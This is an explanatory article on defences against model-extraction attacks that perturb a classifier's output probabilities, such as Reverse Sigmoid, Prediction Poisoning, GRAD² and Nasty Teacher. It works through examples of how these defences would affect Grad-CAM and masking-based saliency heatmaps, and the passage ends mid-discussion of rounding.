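# Do Defences That Perturb a Model's Outputs Preserve Its Saliency Heatmaps?

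## Model extraction, perturbed probabilities and saliency heatmaps

In model extraction, or model stealing, someone trains a copy of a machine-learning model on the model's answers to queries. Any company that sells predictions over the internet runs this risk, since each answer can serve as a training example. One family of defences, output perturbation, alters the class probabilities in each answer so that the answers make worse training examples. But the software that draws saliency heatmaps, which show how important each region of an input is to a prediction, often uses the same probabilities or their gradients. A change meant to spoil a copy could therefore also mislead an honest user who wants to know why a model labelled a scan as diseased.

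The protected model is the one its owner doesn't want copied (papers usually call it the "victim" or "target"). The clone is the attacker's copy, which papers also call a "substitute", "surrogate" or "knockoff".

### One photograph through a classifier

Suppose a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and fox, is given a photograph of a cat beside a houseplant. The classifier is a convolutional neural network, a stack of layers in which small filters slide across the image. Each filter, or channel, produces a grid of numbers called an activation map, with large values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The final layers turn these maps into one raw score per class, called a logit. In this example, the logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox.

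Logits can take any value, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. With z for a logit and p for a probability:

p(cat) = exp(z(cat)) / [exp(z(cat)) + exp(z(dog)) + exp(z(fox))]

The three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox.

Services differ in what they return to the customer. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence values along with the label. According to *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022), some later services returned only the highest probabilities, the top 2% for the OpenAI API and the top 0.03% for AI21 Studio.

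### What an attacker does with the answers

The standard extraction method comes from Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*. The attacker sends many images to the service, stores each one with the probabilities it returns, and trains a new network on these pairs. The images needn't resemble the protected model's training data, and the new network can have a different architecture. The researchers made a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still treats this as the standard setting. Some newer attacks, such as MAZE and DFME, generate their own query images, but *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that they need millions of queries, while the knockoff method needs thousands.

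Training usually minimises the cross-entropy, −Σ y log q, where y is the returned probability for a class, q is the clone's probability for it, and the sum runs over all classes. For a given set of returned probabilities, the cross-entropy is smallest when q equals y for every class. Training on the photograph therefore moves the clone's probabilities towards 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These contain more information than the label "cat" because they also show that the protected model gives dog a higher probability than fox.

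*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) defines two common ways to score the result. Accuracy is the share of test images that the clone labels correctly. Fidelity is the share on which the clone and the protected model give the same label, right or wrong. Clones can do well on accuracy. In *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019), the knockoff attack used 50,000 queries against a model that recognises 256 kinds of object (the Caltech256 dataset) and reached 74.6% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for the protected model.

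An attacker may extract a model to avoid paying per query. Tramèr and colleagues add that the attacker may also want to recover private training data or learn how to evade a spam or malware filter.

### Why owners alter the probabilities and keep the label

The obvious countermeasure is to return only the label. Without confidence values, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times more queries to extract certain simple models and small neural networks. Oliynyk and colleagues report that in every earlier paper that compared labels with probabilities, probabilities produced better clones.

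How much the probabilities help an attacker varies between datasets. When the service in *Prediction Poisoning* returned only labels, the knockoff attack lost 0.2% accuracy on CIFAR10, which has ten classes, and as much as 23.4% on CUB200, which has 200 bird species. Oliynyk and colleagues gave their attacker only labels for 10,000 images from outside the original training set, and the clone scored 84.83%, compared with 93.61% for the protected model. Hiding the probabilities therefore gives little protection on tasks with few classes, and it takes information away from every honest customer.

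Output perturbation aims for a better trade-off between hindering attackers and serving customers. The owner adds a change δ to the true probabilities y and returns ỹ = y + δ, which must still be a valid set of probabilities. For the cat photograph, the service might return 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40 in place of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A customer who only reads the label still gets "cat", but a clone trained on the answer learns to give "fox" a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.09. Orekondy and colleagues base their defence on the fact that both parties see the prediction but only the attacker trains on it.

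Owners can require the top class to stay on top after δ is added, as the add-on layer in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018) does, or they can cap the total size of the change, which in the cat example is 0.17 + 0.14 + 0.31 = 0.62. *Prediction Poisoning* imposes the cap in its main version and adds the top-class rule in a variant. Neither limit refers to heatmaps. The top-class rule preserves accuracy completely, but it does not determine how the returned cat probability changes when the picture changes slightly, and heatmaps depend on that change.

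### Heatmaps from gradients

Owners have their own reasons to offer heatmaps. Lee, Han and Lee (2022), in *Model Stealing Defense against Exploiting Information Leak*, mention diagnosing a model's behaviour, checking for unfair decisions and meeting legal requirements. But owners have also paid for data and training, and a clone would give away the benefit. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, call the trade-off between protecting a model and keeping it useful to legitimate users a critical challenge for existing defences. Usable explanations are part of what makes a model useful to those users.

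The simplest heatmap is the input gradient. For each pixel, it records how fast the class score would change if that pixel's brightness changed slightly. Gradient times Input, usually written Gradient ⊙ Input, multiplies that rate by the pixel's actual value:

H(i) = x(i) · ∂y/∂x(i)

Here x(i) is the value of pixel i and y is the score of the class in question. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value can reverse the ranking of two pixels. Let y = 3x(1) + x(2), with x(1) = 0.1 and x(2) = 0.9. The input gradient is 3 for the first pixel and 1 for the second, so the first looks more important. The products are 0.3 and 0.9, so the second looks more important. Both maps are valid, because the gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, while the product measures how much each pixel contributed to the score (exactly, in this linear case).

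Gradients can also understate an input's importance. Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, illustrate this with an S-shaped curve that depends on a single input. Far along the curve the slope is almost zero, so the gradient gives that input almost no importance even though nothing else affects the result. Lee and colleagues prefer the product partly because it is less affected by this saturation.

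Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works on the activation maps of the last convolutional layer, where the network has already picked out parts of objects but still keeps track of where they are. Write Aₖ for the activation map of channel k, Z for the number of cells in it, and y for the class score. Each channel gets a weight, the average of the gradients over its cells:

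αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The heatmap is the positive part of the weighted sum of the activation maps:

H(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose the last layer has two channels and four cells, which cover the cat's head, the plant, the cat's body and a bare wall.

| Region | Channel 1: activation | Channel 1: gradient | Channel 2: activation | Channel 2: gradient | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
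| Head | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Plant | 0 | 0.4 | 4 | −0.1 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Body | 2 | 0.6 | 2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wall | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The gradients average 0.5 for channel 1 and −0.25 for channel 2. For the body, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The plant's weighted sum is negative, so the last step sets it to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because those regions probably belong to other classes, and they found that the maps located objects less well without this step. Real maps are coarse too, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used. Software then rescales the values, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and lays it over the photograph. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, calls this routine standard.

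The original Grad-CAM takes y to be the logit, the score before the softmax, and Cai notes that this is still the typical choice. Lee and colleagues instead write the formula with the class probability. The choice matters for defences because output perturbation changes the probabilities after the logits are computed, so a map made from the original logits is unaffected.

### Heatmaps from masking

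Computing gradients requires access to the model's internals, which a paying customer seldom has. Masking methods need only queries. They hide part of the image, submit the result and record how the class probability changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods all measure the effect of removing features, but differ in how they remove them, which model output they observe and how they summarise the changes.

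Occlusion blanks out one patch at a time and records how much the score falls. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) multiplies the image by many random masks and weights each mask by the resulting class probability (*Explaining What Machines See*, 2025), so a region scores highly if the probability tends to stay high when that region is visible. LIME switches patches of similar pixels on and off at random and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, whose coefficients become the heatmap. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which defines a region's importance as its average contribution over all the combinations of other regions it could join. The number of model runs needed to calculate this exactly doubles with each added region and passes a million at 20, so in practice people approximate it.

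Each mask requires one query, so a map from 1,000 masks would cost 50 cents at the minimum price Google set in 2016, which was 50 cents per thousand queries. The distinction between mask-based and gradient methods is also less sharp than it seems, since Cai and Wunder estimate gradient-like maps from queries alone.

### Three heatmaps for one photograph

There are therefore three kinds of heatmap. The owner computes a clean heatmap from the unaltered model, and a defended heatmap from the altered output or an altered model. The user assembles a query-built heatmap by masking the input and comparing the returned scores. Whether a defence preserves the heatmap is a separate question for each kind, and the answer can differ across all three even for a single hypothetical defence.

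Suppose the service alters its probabilities by a fixed smooth rule and always keeps "cat" as the most probable label. A user sends the whole photograph, then a copy with the cat's head hidden, then a copy with the plant hidden.

| Image sent | True cat probability | Returned cat probability |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Head hidden | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Plant hidden | 0.70 | 0.48 |

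The clean heatmap doesn't change, because the owner runs Grad-CAM on the original logits. It is the map worked out above, with the head brightest and the plant at zero. If the owner gives this map to customers, they get an intact explanation, but so does any attacker among them.

The defended heatmap is badly wrong, even though the label stays correct. Near the whole photograph, the returned cat probability falls from 0.50 to 0.48 as the true one rises from 0.67 to 0.70. If we assume for simplicity that the activations affect only the cat logit, Grad-CAM on the returned probability multiplies every gradient by the same negative number. Rescaling the map removes the size of that number but not its sign. The two channel weights become proportional to −0.5 and 0.25, and the weighted sums for head, plant and body become proportional to −2, 1 and −0.5. After the positive-part step, only the plant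 is highlighted.

The query-built heatmap is only partly preserved. On the true probabilities, occlusion would give the head an importance of 0.22 and the plant −0.03, so the plant counted slightly against "cat". On the returned probabilities, the head gets 0.08 and the plant 0.02. The head still comes first, but by a much smaller margin, and the plant now seems to support the prediction. A fixed rule is also fairly favourable to this user, because occlusion subtracts one answer from another and the rule's changes to the two answers can partly cancel. The changes need not cancel if a defence chooses each one separately, as *Prediction Poisoning* does.

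Lee and colleagues adjust a copy of the protected model's weights for each query and take both the probabilities and the heatmap from that copy. The adjustment penalises any change in the order of the heatmap's values. The optimisation therefore aims to preserve the heatmap, and an experiment can measure how closely it does so.

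## Output-perturbation experiments that measured accuracy but not heatmaps

Unlike Lee and colleagues, the researchers who designed the best-known output perturbations did not consider heatmaps. They measured the accuracy of the clone and the protected model, and most also measured how far the returned probabilities had moved. Their formulas still determine the probabilities that a heatmap user has to work with.

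### Rounding and top-label-only answers

Rounding is the mildest alteration. Rounded to one decimal place, the cat photograph's probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 become 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. An owner can go further and return only the few most probable classes, or only the top label. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy and colleagues treated returning only the label as the limit of this approach. However coarse the numbers get, the top label stays the same, so an attacker can use it and ignore the numbers. In many of their tests, though not those on bird species, clones trained on labels alone came within 1% of the accuracy of clones trained on full probabilities.

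A defence that changes a model's output scores but keeps the predicted label can, at best, force an attacker to train on the labels instead.

### Reverse Sigmoid

Reverse Sigmoid, the add-on layer from *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, was designed to do exactly that. It sits after the softmax and bends each probability towards the middle of the scale:

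ŷ(j) = α · ( y(j) − β · [ s(γ · s⁻¹(y(j))) − 1/2 ] )

Here s is the sigmoid function, s(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its inverse, s⁻¹(y) = ln(y/(1 − y)), turns a probability back into something like a logit. The layer multiplies that value by γ, applies s, subtracts one half and multiplies the result by β. It subtracts this from the original probability, then uses α to rescale all the classes so that they sum to 1. Before rescaling, probabilities above one half fall and those below it rise. With β = 1 and γ = 0.2, the cat photograph's probabilities become 0.56, 0.26 and 0.18.

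An attacker might hope to run the formula backwards, but the curve has a hump. Take a model with only two classes, where α is always 1, and keep the same β and γ. A true probability of 0.76 comes out as 0.70. As the true value rises to about 0.95, the output climbs to about 0.81. Then it turns down, and at a true value of 0.999 it is back at 0.70. Someone who receives 0.70 can't tell a fairly confident model from an almost certain one. With K classes there can be as many as 2ᴷ candidate answers per image. (Beyond the hump the returned score falls as the true one rises, so a gradient taken through the layer would have the wrong sign.)

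IBM researchers tested the layer they designed on five image datasets and one set of film reviews, against an attacker with 19,200 queries. On CIFAR-10, the clone reached 36% accuracy, while the protected model scored 73%, down from 75% before the defence. They report that the defence lowered the clone's accuracy by at least 20% on all six datasets. Attackers gained little from knowing about the defence. A clone with the same layer built in agreed with the original model on 10% of CIFAR-10 images, and agreement was 22% when the attackers trained a small network to undo the distortion.

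Training on the top label alone worked much better, with 78% agreement. The lasting disadvantage for the attacker is therefore the extra queries that labels require. On CIFAR-10, an attacker using labels needed 19,200 queries to reach a level that an undefended model's probabilities gave after 4,800, four times as many. The paper's headline factor of 64 comes from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and also from an undefended model, where 300 images with probabilities gave 97% agreement and 19,200 images with labels gave 96%.

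The formula also only approximates the rule that the top class must not change. The protected CIFAR-10 model kept its original label for 85% of test images. Accuracy hardly changed, presumably because many of the changed labels had already been wrong or became right.

### Prediction Poisoning and GRAD²

Reverse Sigmoid applies the same curve to every answer, whereas Prediction Poisoning alters each answer according to the expected effect on the clone's training.

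A neural network learns by shifting its weights in a direction computed from each training example. If the answer is y, that direction is u = Gᵀy, where each row of the matrix G gives the shift that would most quickly raise the clone's log-probability for one class. An altered answer ỹ produces a different direction, a = Gᵀỹ. The defence looks for the ỹ that makes the angle θ between the two as wide as possible, by maximising

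2(1 − cos θ) = ‖ a/‖a‖ − u/‖u‖ ‖²

The owner can't see the clone, so Orekondy and colleagues computed G on a stand-in network. A fixed network with random weights worked best. The algorithm then tries each corner of the probability simplex, which is the set of all valid probability lists. At a corner, one class has probability 1 and the others have 0. It picks the corner y* that gives the widest angle and returns a mixture:

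ỹ = (1 − α)y + αy*

The weight α is the largest that the owner's limit on the total change allows. Suppose the fox corner is selected for the cat photograph and the limit is 0.5. Then α is about 0.27, and the service returns 0.49 for cat, 0.17 for dog and 0.34 for fox. With a limit above about 0.67, fox would get a higher probability than cat. The label-preserving variant avoids this by searching only among answers that keep cat as the most probable label.

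Orekondy and colleagues tested their defence on six image classifiers against four attacks, each with 50,000 queries. When the accuracy of the owner's model fell by 1–2%, the clone's fell by 30–53% on MNIST and by 13–28% on CUB200, a bird dataset. For example, the defence reduced the accuracy of the knockoff attack's clone on CUB200 from 65.1% to 41.9%. It also needed smaller changes to the outputs than Reverse Sigmoid did. On MNIST, it kept the clone's accuracy below 80% with 0.63 times as much total change.

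In a further test, the attacker discarded the probabilities and used only the labels. Against the label-preserving variant and Reverse Sigmoid, the clone recovered up to its full undefended accuracy. The main version, which sometimes returns a wrong label, still lowered the clone's accuracy by 9 percentage points. Much of the protection that survives a label-only attack therefore comes from returning some wrong labels, which honest customers also receive.

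Computing G takes one backward pass through the stand-in network per class, which is slow when there are thousands of classes. GRAD², the defence from *How to Steer Your Adversary*, avoids computing all of G. The owner chooses a direction z in which to push the clone's weights, and the algorithm maximises the overlap between Gᵀỹ and z. Two extra differentiation steps give the vector Gz, which contains one value for each class. The algorithm then moves probability to the class with the highest value, taking it from the class with the lowest value first. The result is provably optimal for a given stand-in network and limit.

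The two methods can return quite different numbers under the same limit. Suppose fox is again the most valuable class, dog is the least valuable and the limit is 0.5. GRAD² adds 0.25 to fox, taking dog's entire 0.24 and the remaining 0.01 from cat. It returns 0.66 for fox, 0.00 for dog and 0.34 for cat, while Prediction Poisoning returned 0.49, 0.17 and 0.34. A customer who watches only the cat score would barely notice the change to this one answer.

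GRAD² also uses the same z for every query, so that its effects on the clone add up over training instead of cancelling. On CIFAR-10, against an attacker who had relevant images, it raised the clone's error from 9% to 16.4% while raising the owner's error by one point. Under the same conditions, Prediction Poisoning raised the clone's error to 12.6%. Training on labels alone gave the attacker a higher error in most settings, though it worked better when the owner perturbed the outputs strongly.

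### Nasty Teacher retrains the model

The defences above edit only a model's outputs, so the heatmap from the owner's original model is unchanged. *Undistillable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2021) changes the model itself. Its Nasty Teacher network predicts the right label but gives misleading probabilities for the other classes.

The owner first trains a normal network N and freezes it. A second network T then learns to minimise

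H(label, p_T) − ω τ² KL(p_T, p_N)

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy with the true label, and keeping it low keeps T accurate. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far T's probabilities are from N's. It has a minus sign, so training pushes the two apart, and the weight ω sets how strongly. For the KL term, both networks divide their logits by a temperature τ before the softmax, which flattens the probabilities and raises those of the less likely classes. When shown a bird, a normal network typically gives one peak, at "bird", while the nasty one might give a second peak at "dog".

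Ma and colleagues gave the attacker the original training images with their true labels, which is more than most attackers would have. On CIFAR-100, the small network MobileNetV2 reached 69.12% accuracy when trained on this data alone and 73.11% when it also learned from a normal ResNet-18's outputs. When it learned from the nasty ResNet-18 instead, it reached 3.45%. Larger clones lost less accuracy, and a ResNet-18 clone scored 2.63 points lower than when trained on the data alone. The nasty model's own accuracy was 77.42%, compared with 77.44% for the normal model.

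Ma and colleagues also plotted the network's features just before the last layer. These looked much like a normal network's even though the outputs had shifted heavily, so they concluded that the retraining mainly changes the final layer. If so, Grad-CAM's activation maps would stay roughly the same, but the gradients that weight them would change. This is a plausible guess from a plot of CIFAR-10 features, but the paper does not test it. An owner who wants a clean heatmap would have to keep the normal network as well and run the explanation on that.

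### What later attacks recovered

Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the Undistillable*, showed that Nasty Teacher's misleading probabilities still held useful information. When they processed the outputs before training on them, the CIFAR-100 accuracy of a MobileNetV2 clone of a nasty ResNet-50 rose from 3.03% to 71.66%. A normal ResNet-50 would have brought it to 72.22%, so the defence had almost no effect left in that setting. They also turned their method into a stronger version of Nasty Teacher, which lowered the protected model's accuracy by less than 2%.

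*Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* (Ye, Hamidi and Yang, 2025) used a stricter test. A defence fails if any known training method produces a clone that is more accurate than the same network trained without using the protected model. Reverse Sigmoid, Prediction Poisoning and Nasty Teacher all failed, but on CIFAR-100 the best clones were only 0.03 to 1.5 percentage points more accurate. An attacker who already has the labelled training data therefore gains very little from a model defended in this way. The test is less informative about attackers without such data.

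Ye and colleagues' own defence trains the model to give nearly the same probabilities to all images of one class. None of the seven methods they tried extracted anything useful from it, and the protected ResNet-50 was slightly more accurate than the unprotected one (78.72% compared with 77.81%). The defence could make it harder to build a heatmap from queries. If a partly masked image of a cat gets the same probabilities as the full image, hiding the head has no visible effect until the label changes.

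Attacks that generate their own images have also improved. *Model-Guardian* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested seven of them, with up to 20 million queries each. Without a defence, the strongest produced a CIFAR-10 clone with 94.02% accuracy. Reverse Sigmoid, Prediction Poisoning and Nasty Teacher each reduced that to about 69%, which still leaves a usable copy. Other attacks don't need the probabilities. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) describes a way to extract networks that classify the nodes of a graph, using few queries and only the predicted class. The attack still outperformed competing attacks when the service deliberately flipped 10% of its labels.

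Theory supports the same conclusion for random noise, the simplest perturbation. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) analysed what an attacker can learn when a model's owner adds independent noise to each answer. Without noise, the attacker can recover a linear model with d coefficients from d queries. With noise, the attacker needs more queries, but the attacker's error still shrinks steadily towards zero. They conclude that an effective perturbation has to depend on the query.

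*ADS-C* (2026) adapts to classifiers a method that uses a hidden stand-in clone to find, for each query, the change that would most harm a real clone. This resembles Prediction Poisoning. In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept independent noise and tried to make the damage it does predictable. They add Gaussian noise to the logits, scaled to the typical gap between the two highest, and prove how many queries per image an attacker needs to recover the clean logits. Across more than thirty combinations of model and dataset, the curves fitted to each model had average errors of 0.6–1.4%. A customer comparing masked images would face the same noise and would also have to pay for repeated queries to average it out.

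### What counted as useful to an honest user

Every one of these defences needs some definition of an acceptable answer.

| Source | Defence or analysis | Usefulness to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* | Reverse Sigmoid | Accuracy; three measures of the distance between altered and original probabilities |
| Orekondy and colleagues | Prediction Poisoning | Accuracy; total size of the change |
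| *How to Steer Your Adversary* | GRAD² | Classification error; total size of the change, averaged over queries |
| Ma and colleagues | Nasty Teacher | Accuracy |
| Jandial and colleagues | Stronger Nasty Teacher | Accuracy |
| Yang and colleagues | Model-Guardian | Accuracy; rate of false alarms; class order, kept by design |
| Ye and colleagues | Nearly identical answers within a class | Accuracy |
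| Wang and colleagues | Theory of query-dependent perturbation | Average difference between returned and true answers |

Accuracy is the weakest of these measures, because a model's owner can flatten the probabilities almost completely without changing any labels. *How to Steer Your Adversary* makes this objection to Reverse Sigmoid, which looked excellent on classification error but needed very large changes to the probabilities. The paper therefore also reports how much the probabilities changed in its GRAD² experiments.

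Even a limit on the size of the change gives a heatmap user little protection. Suppose the total change across classes is limited to 0.5. Any gain in one class must be matched by losses in others, so the cat score can move by up to 0.25. If the two scores that occlusion compares move in opposite directions, their difference can be wrong by 0.5, more than twice the true difference of 0.22 for the cat's head. The limit would have to be well below 0.22 to guarantee that the head still looked important. GRAD² was tested at average changes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, so the changes on individual images could be larger.

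None of the papers checks a heatmap of the protected model directly. The Reverse Sigmoid paper plots agreement and output curves, and the main texts on Prediction Poisoning and GRAD² contain no heatmaps. Both Nasty Teacher papers include charts of class probabilities and scatter plots of internal features. Ma and colleagues also show images reconstructed from the network, which come out as distorted noise when the teacher is nasty. These images show what an attacker could recover, but not which parts of an input image support a prediction. Yang and colleagues print class activation maps, which are closely related to Grad-CAM, but the maps explain their attack detector rather than the protected classifier.

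The omission of heatmaps is odd for GRAD². The abstract of *How to Steer Your Adversary* lists "prediction explanations" among the things companies may withhold for fear of theft, and presents better defences as an alternative to withholding them. Yet the experiments measure only classification error and the size of the change to the outputs.

Definitions of usefulness have hardly changed since. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes the drawback of output perturbation as a trade-off between accuracy and security. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) defines usefulness as the share of honest queries for which the top class is correct.

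### Model-Guardian and the users who need scores

Yang and colleagues are unusually explicit about whom they have in mind. Normal users, they write, rely "only on top-1 classification or the order of probabilities". Their defence follows from that assumption. A detector judges whether each query image looks computer-generated. If it does, the service adds the same constant r to all K class probabilities and divides by the new total:

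p″(j) = (p(j) + r) / (1 + K·r)

Model-Guardian returns the true probabilities for queries it doesn't flag and alters the rest. It cuts a customer off if more than half of their first 50,000 queries look suspicious. Detection and alteration together held the strongest CIFAR-10 clone to 14.93% accuracy, compared with 61.15% for alteration alone. Adaptive Misinformation had used an earlier version of this kind of selective alteration, which *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists among current defences.

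The assumption fails for anyone who builds a heatmap from scores, though it is reasonable for an app that sorts holiday photographs. It fails because occlusion, RISE, LIME and SHAP can all use the size of a score, and a change in that size usually leaves the class order intact. The three versions of the cat photograph from the earlier example illustrate this with r = 0.5, the value Yang and colleagues used in their main test of the alteration.

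| | True probabilities | All three images flagged | Only the masked images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat score, whole photograph | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Cat score, head hidden | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Cat score, plant hidden | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Importance of the head | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Importance of the plant | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.19 |

The class order is correct in every answer. When the detector flags all three images, the heatmap is also preserved, because every importance shrinks by the same factor of 2.5, which rescaling the map undoes. A customer or attacker who knew r could recover the exact probabilities. When the detector flags only the masked images, the heatmap shows the plant as strong evidence for "cat", although under the true scores it is slight evidence against.

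It is unclear how often the mixed case would occur, because Yang and colleagues report no test on photographs with parts hidden. They trained the detector to recognise the traces that image generators leave, and a photograph with a grey square over the cat's head does not come from a generator. When the detector judged images one at a time, it wrongly flagged about 4% of ordinary real photographs. If it mistook most masked photographs for generated images, a customer using 1,000 masks per heatmap would lose access after about 50 photographs.

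## What the mathematics predicts for heatmaps from altered probabilities

The published formulas are exact enough to work out how some of the defences would affect a heatmap, although nobody measured heatmaps in those experiments. The main tool is the chain rule, which gives the derivative of one function applied to the output of another.

### The gradient of an altered probability

Write p(1), …, p(K) for the true probabilities of K classes and ỹ(c) for the probability that the service returns for class c. A defence usually computes ỹ(c) from the whole list, because raising one class means lowering others. The chain rule then gives the gradient, as Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, set out for any differentiable function of the probabilities:

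∇ỹ(c) = Σₖ w(k) ∇p(k), where w(k) = ∂ỹ(c)/∂p(k)

The gradient ∇ is the list of derivatives with respect to the pixels or, in Grad-CAM, the activations. Each class probability has its own gradient, and the defence determines the weight of each. Without a defence, class c has weight 1 and the others have weight 0.

Grad-CAM averages the gradients, multiplies the averages by the activation maps, and then removes the negative values. The first two steps are linear, so the same weights apply to the maps they produce. If M(k) is the Grad-CAM map for the probability of class k before the negative values are removed, the defended map at that stage is Σₖ w(k) M(k).

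If only class c has weight, the defended map is the clean map multiplied by one number. A positive number does no harm, because rescaling removes it. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, allow for positive scaling in their definition of a stable explanation because it leaves the relative importance of the features unchanged. A negative number reverses the map, which is why only the houseplant was highlighted in the earlier example. When other classes also have weight, their maps get mixed in, and rescaling can't remove them.

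If the service returns ỹ = p + δ, then ∇ỹ = ∇p + ∇δ, so the error in the gradient is ∇δ, the gradient of the perturbation. The size of δ doesn't appear in it. An owner who tells the software to treat δ as a constant gets the clean gradient, even though the customer still receives the altered probability.

### Cai's theorem

Since Grad-CAM usually starts from logits, it helps to know how a probability map relates to the logit maps. Cai proved that, before the negative values are removed,

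M(c) = p(c) Σₖ p(k) [L(c) − L(k)]

where L(k) is the map for the logit of class k and the sum runs over every class except c. The proof uses the derivative of the softmax. Raising the logit of class c by a small amount raises p(c) by p(c)(1 − p(c)) times that amount, while raising the logit of another class k lowers p(c) by p(c)p(k) times that amount.

A probability map therefore shows what favours a class over the other classes, weighting the most likely ones most heavily. In the cat photograph, the channel weights for the cat logit were 0.5 and −0.25. Suppose the dog logit has weights of 0.4 and −0.1, and the fox logit doesn't depend on either channel.

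| Region | Cat logit map | Dog logit map | Cat minus dog | Cat minus fox | Cat probability map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| Plant | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.16 |
| Body | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the head, the last column is 0.67 × (0.24 × 0.4 + 0.09 × 2.0) = 0.18. In the logit map, the cat's body is a quarter as bright as its head. In the probability map, it is less than a tenth as bright, because a furry body raises the dog logit slightly more than the cat logit. So the two maps can differ noticeably even without a defence.

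### Logits or probabilities?

Researchers disagree about which of these maps is the better explanation, and Cai gives an example for each side. In a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the boxer, while the probability map didn't, because the subtraction removed it. But in a photograph of an axolotl, which the network ResNet-18 recognised with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, only the logit map highlighted the animal. At that confidence, every p(k) in the theorem is close to zero, so the whole probability map shrinks towards zero. Rescaling would restore the pattern in exact arithmetic, but ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ to 1.

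Cai's compromise, ReST, adds the logit to the logarithm of the probability. The resulting map is L(c) + Σₖ p(k) [L(c) − L(k)], which keeps the comparison with other classes but doesn't vanish.

Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities. Training compares the probabilities with the correct answer, so the gradient of one class's probability captures an input's whole effect on the training loss for that class. With logits, this would require the gradients of all the classes. They also point out that logits are partly arbitrary. Adding the same amount t to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged because exp(t) cancels in the softmax. Training does not determine t, which can vary from image to image, so two networks could produce identical probabilities but very different logit maps. Lerma and Lucas acknowledge, however, that Grad-CAM may do better with logits because of the vanishing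 problem.

Lerma and Lucas later demonstrated this in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), using VGG19, a standard image classifier. They summed the activations in the top left cell of its last pooling layer, multiplied the total by 10 and added the result to every logit. The probabilities and their heatmaps stayed exactly the same, but the logit heatmaps moved to the top left corner of the image, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Further training wouldn't repair the network, because the added connection has no effect on the loss.

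Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, accept the objection but still use logits. They compute the heatmap from the logit of the chosen class minus an aggregate of the others, such as their mean, so any amount added equally to all the logits cancels. They tested this method on networks they had fine-tuned for one epoch to push the heatmap to the edges of the image while preserving accuracy. They report that the version using the mean matched Grad-CAM on normal networks and resisted this manipulation significantly better.

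Logits are useful to a model's owner because output perturbations don't change them or the differences between them. However, a logit map explains the original prediction rather than the altered probability the customer receives. If a doctor wants to know why the model labelled a scan as diseased, I think most people would want the map to explain the original prediction, but the doctor can't check that map against the returned probabilities.

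### Rounding and Reverse Sigmoid

This section uses the formulas to derive what a gradient heatmap would look like under each defence. No experiment has tested these predictions.

Rounding is the simplest case and gives the worst result. Rounded to one decimal place, every probability between 0.65 and 0.75 becomes 0.7. The returned value is constant within that range, so its slope is zero, and it jumps at the edges, where the slope doesn't exist. The gradient is therefore zero for almost every image, and the heatmap is blank. A service that returns only the top label has the same problem. Masking does better because it doesn't rely on tiny changes. Hiding the plant raises the true score from 0.67 to 0.70, but the rounded score stays at 0.7, so the plant gets no importance. Hiding the head lowers the true score by 0.22, which still appears as a fall of 0.2 or 0.3 after rounding.

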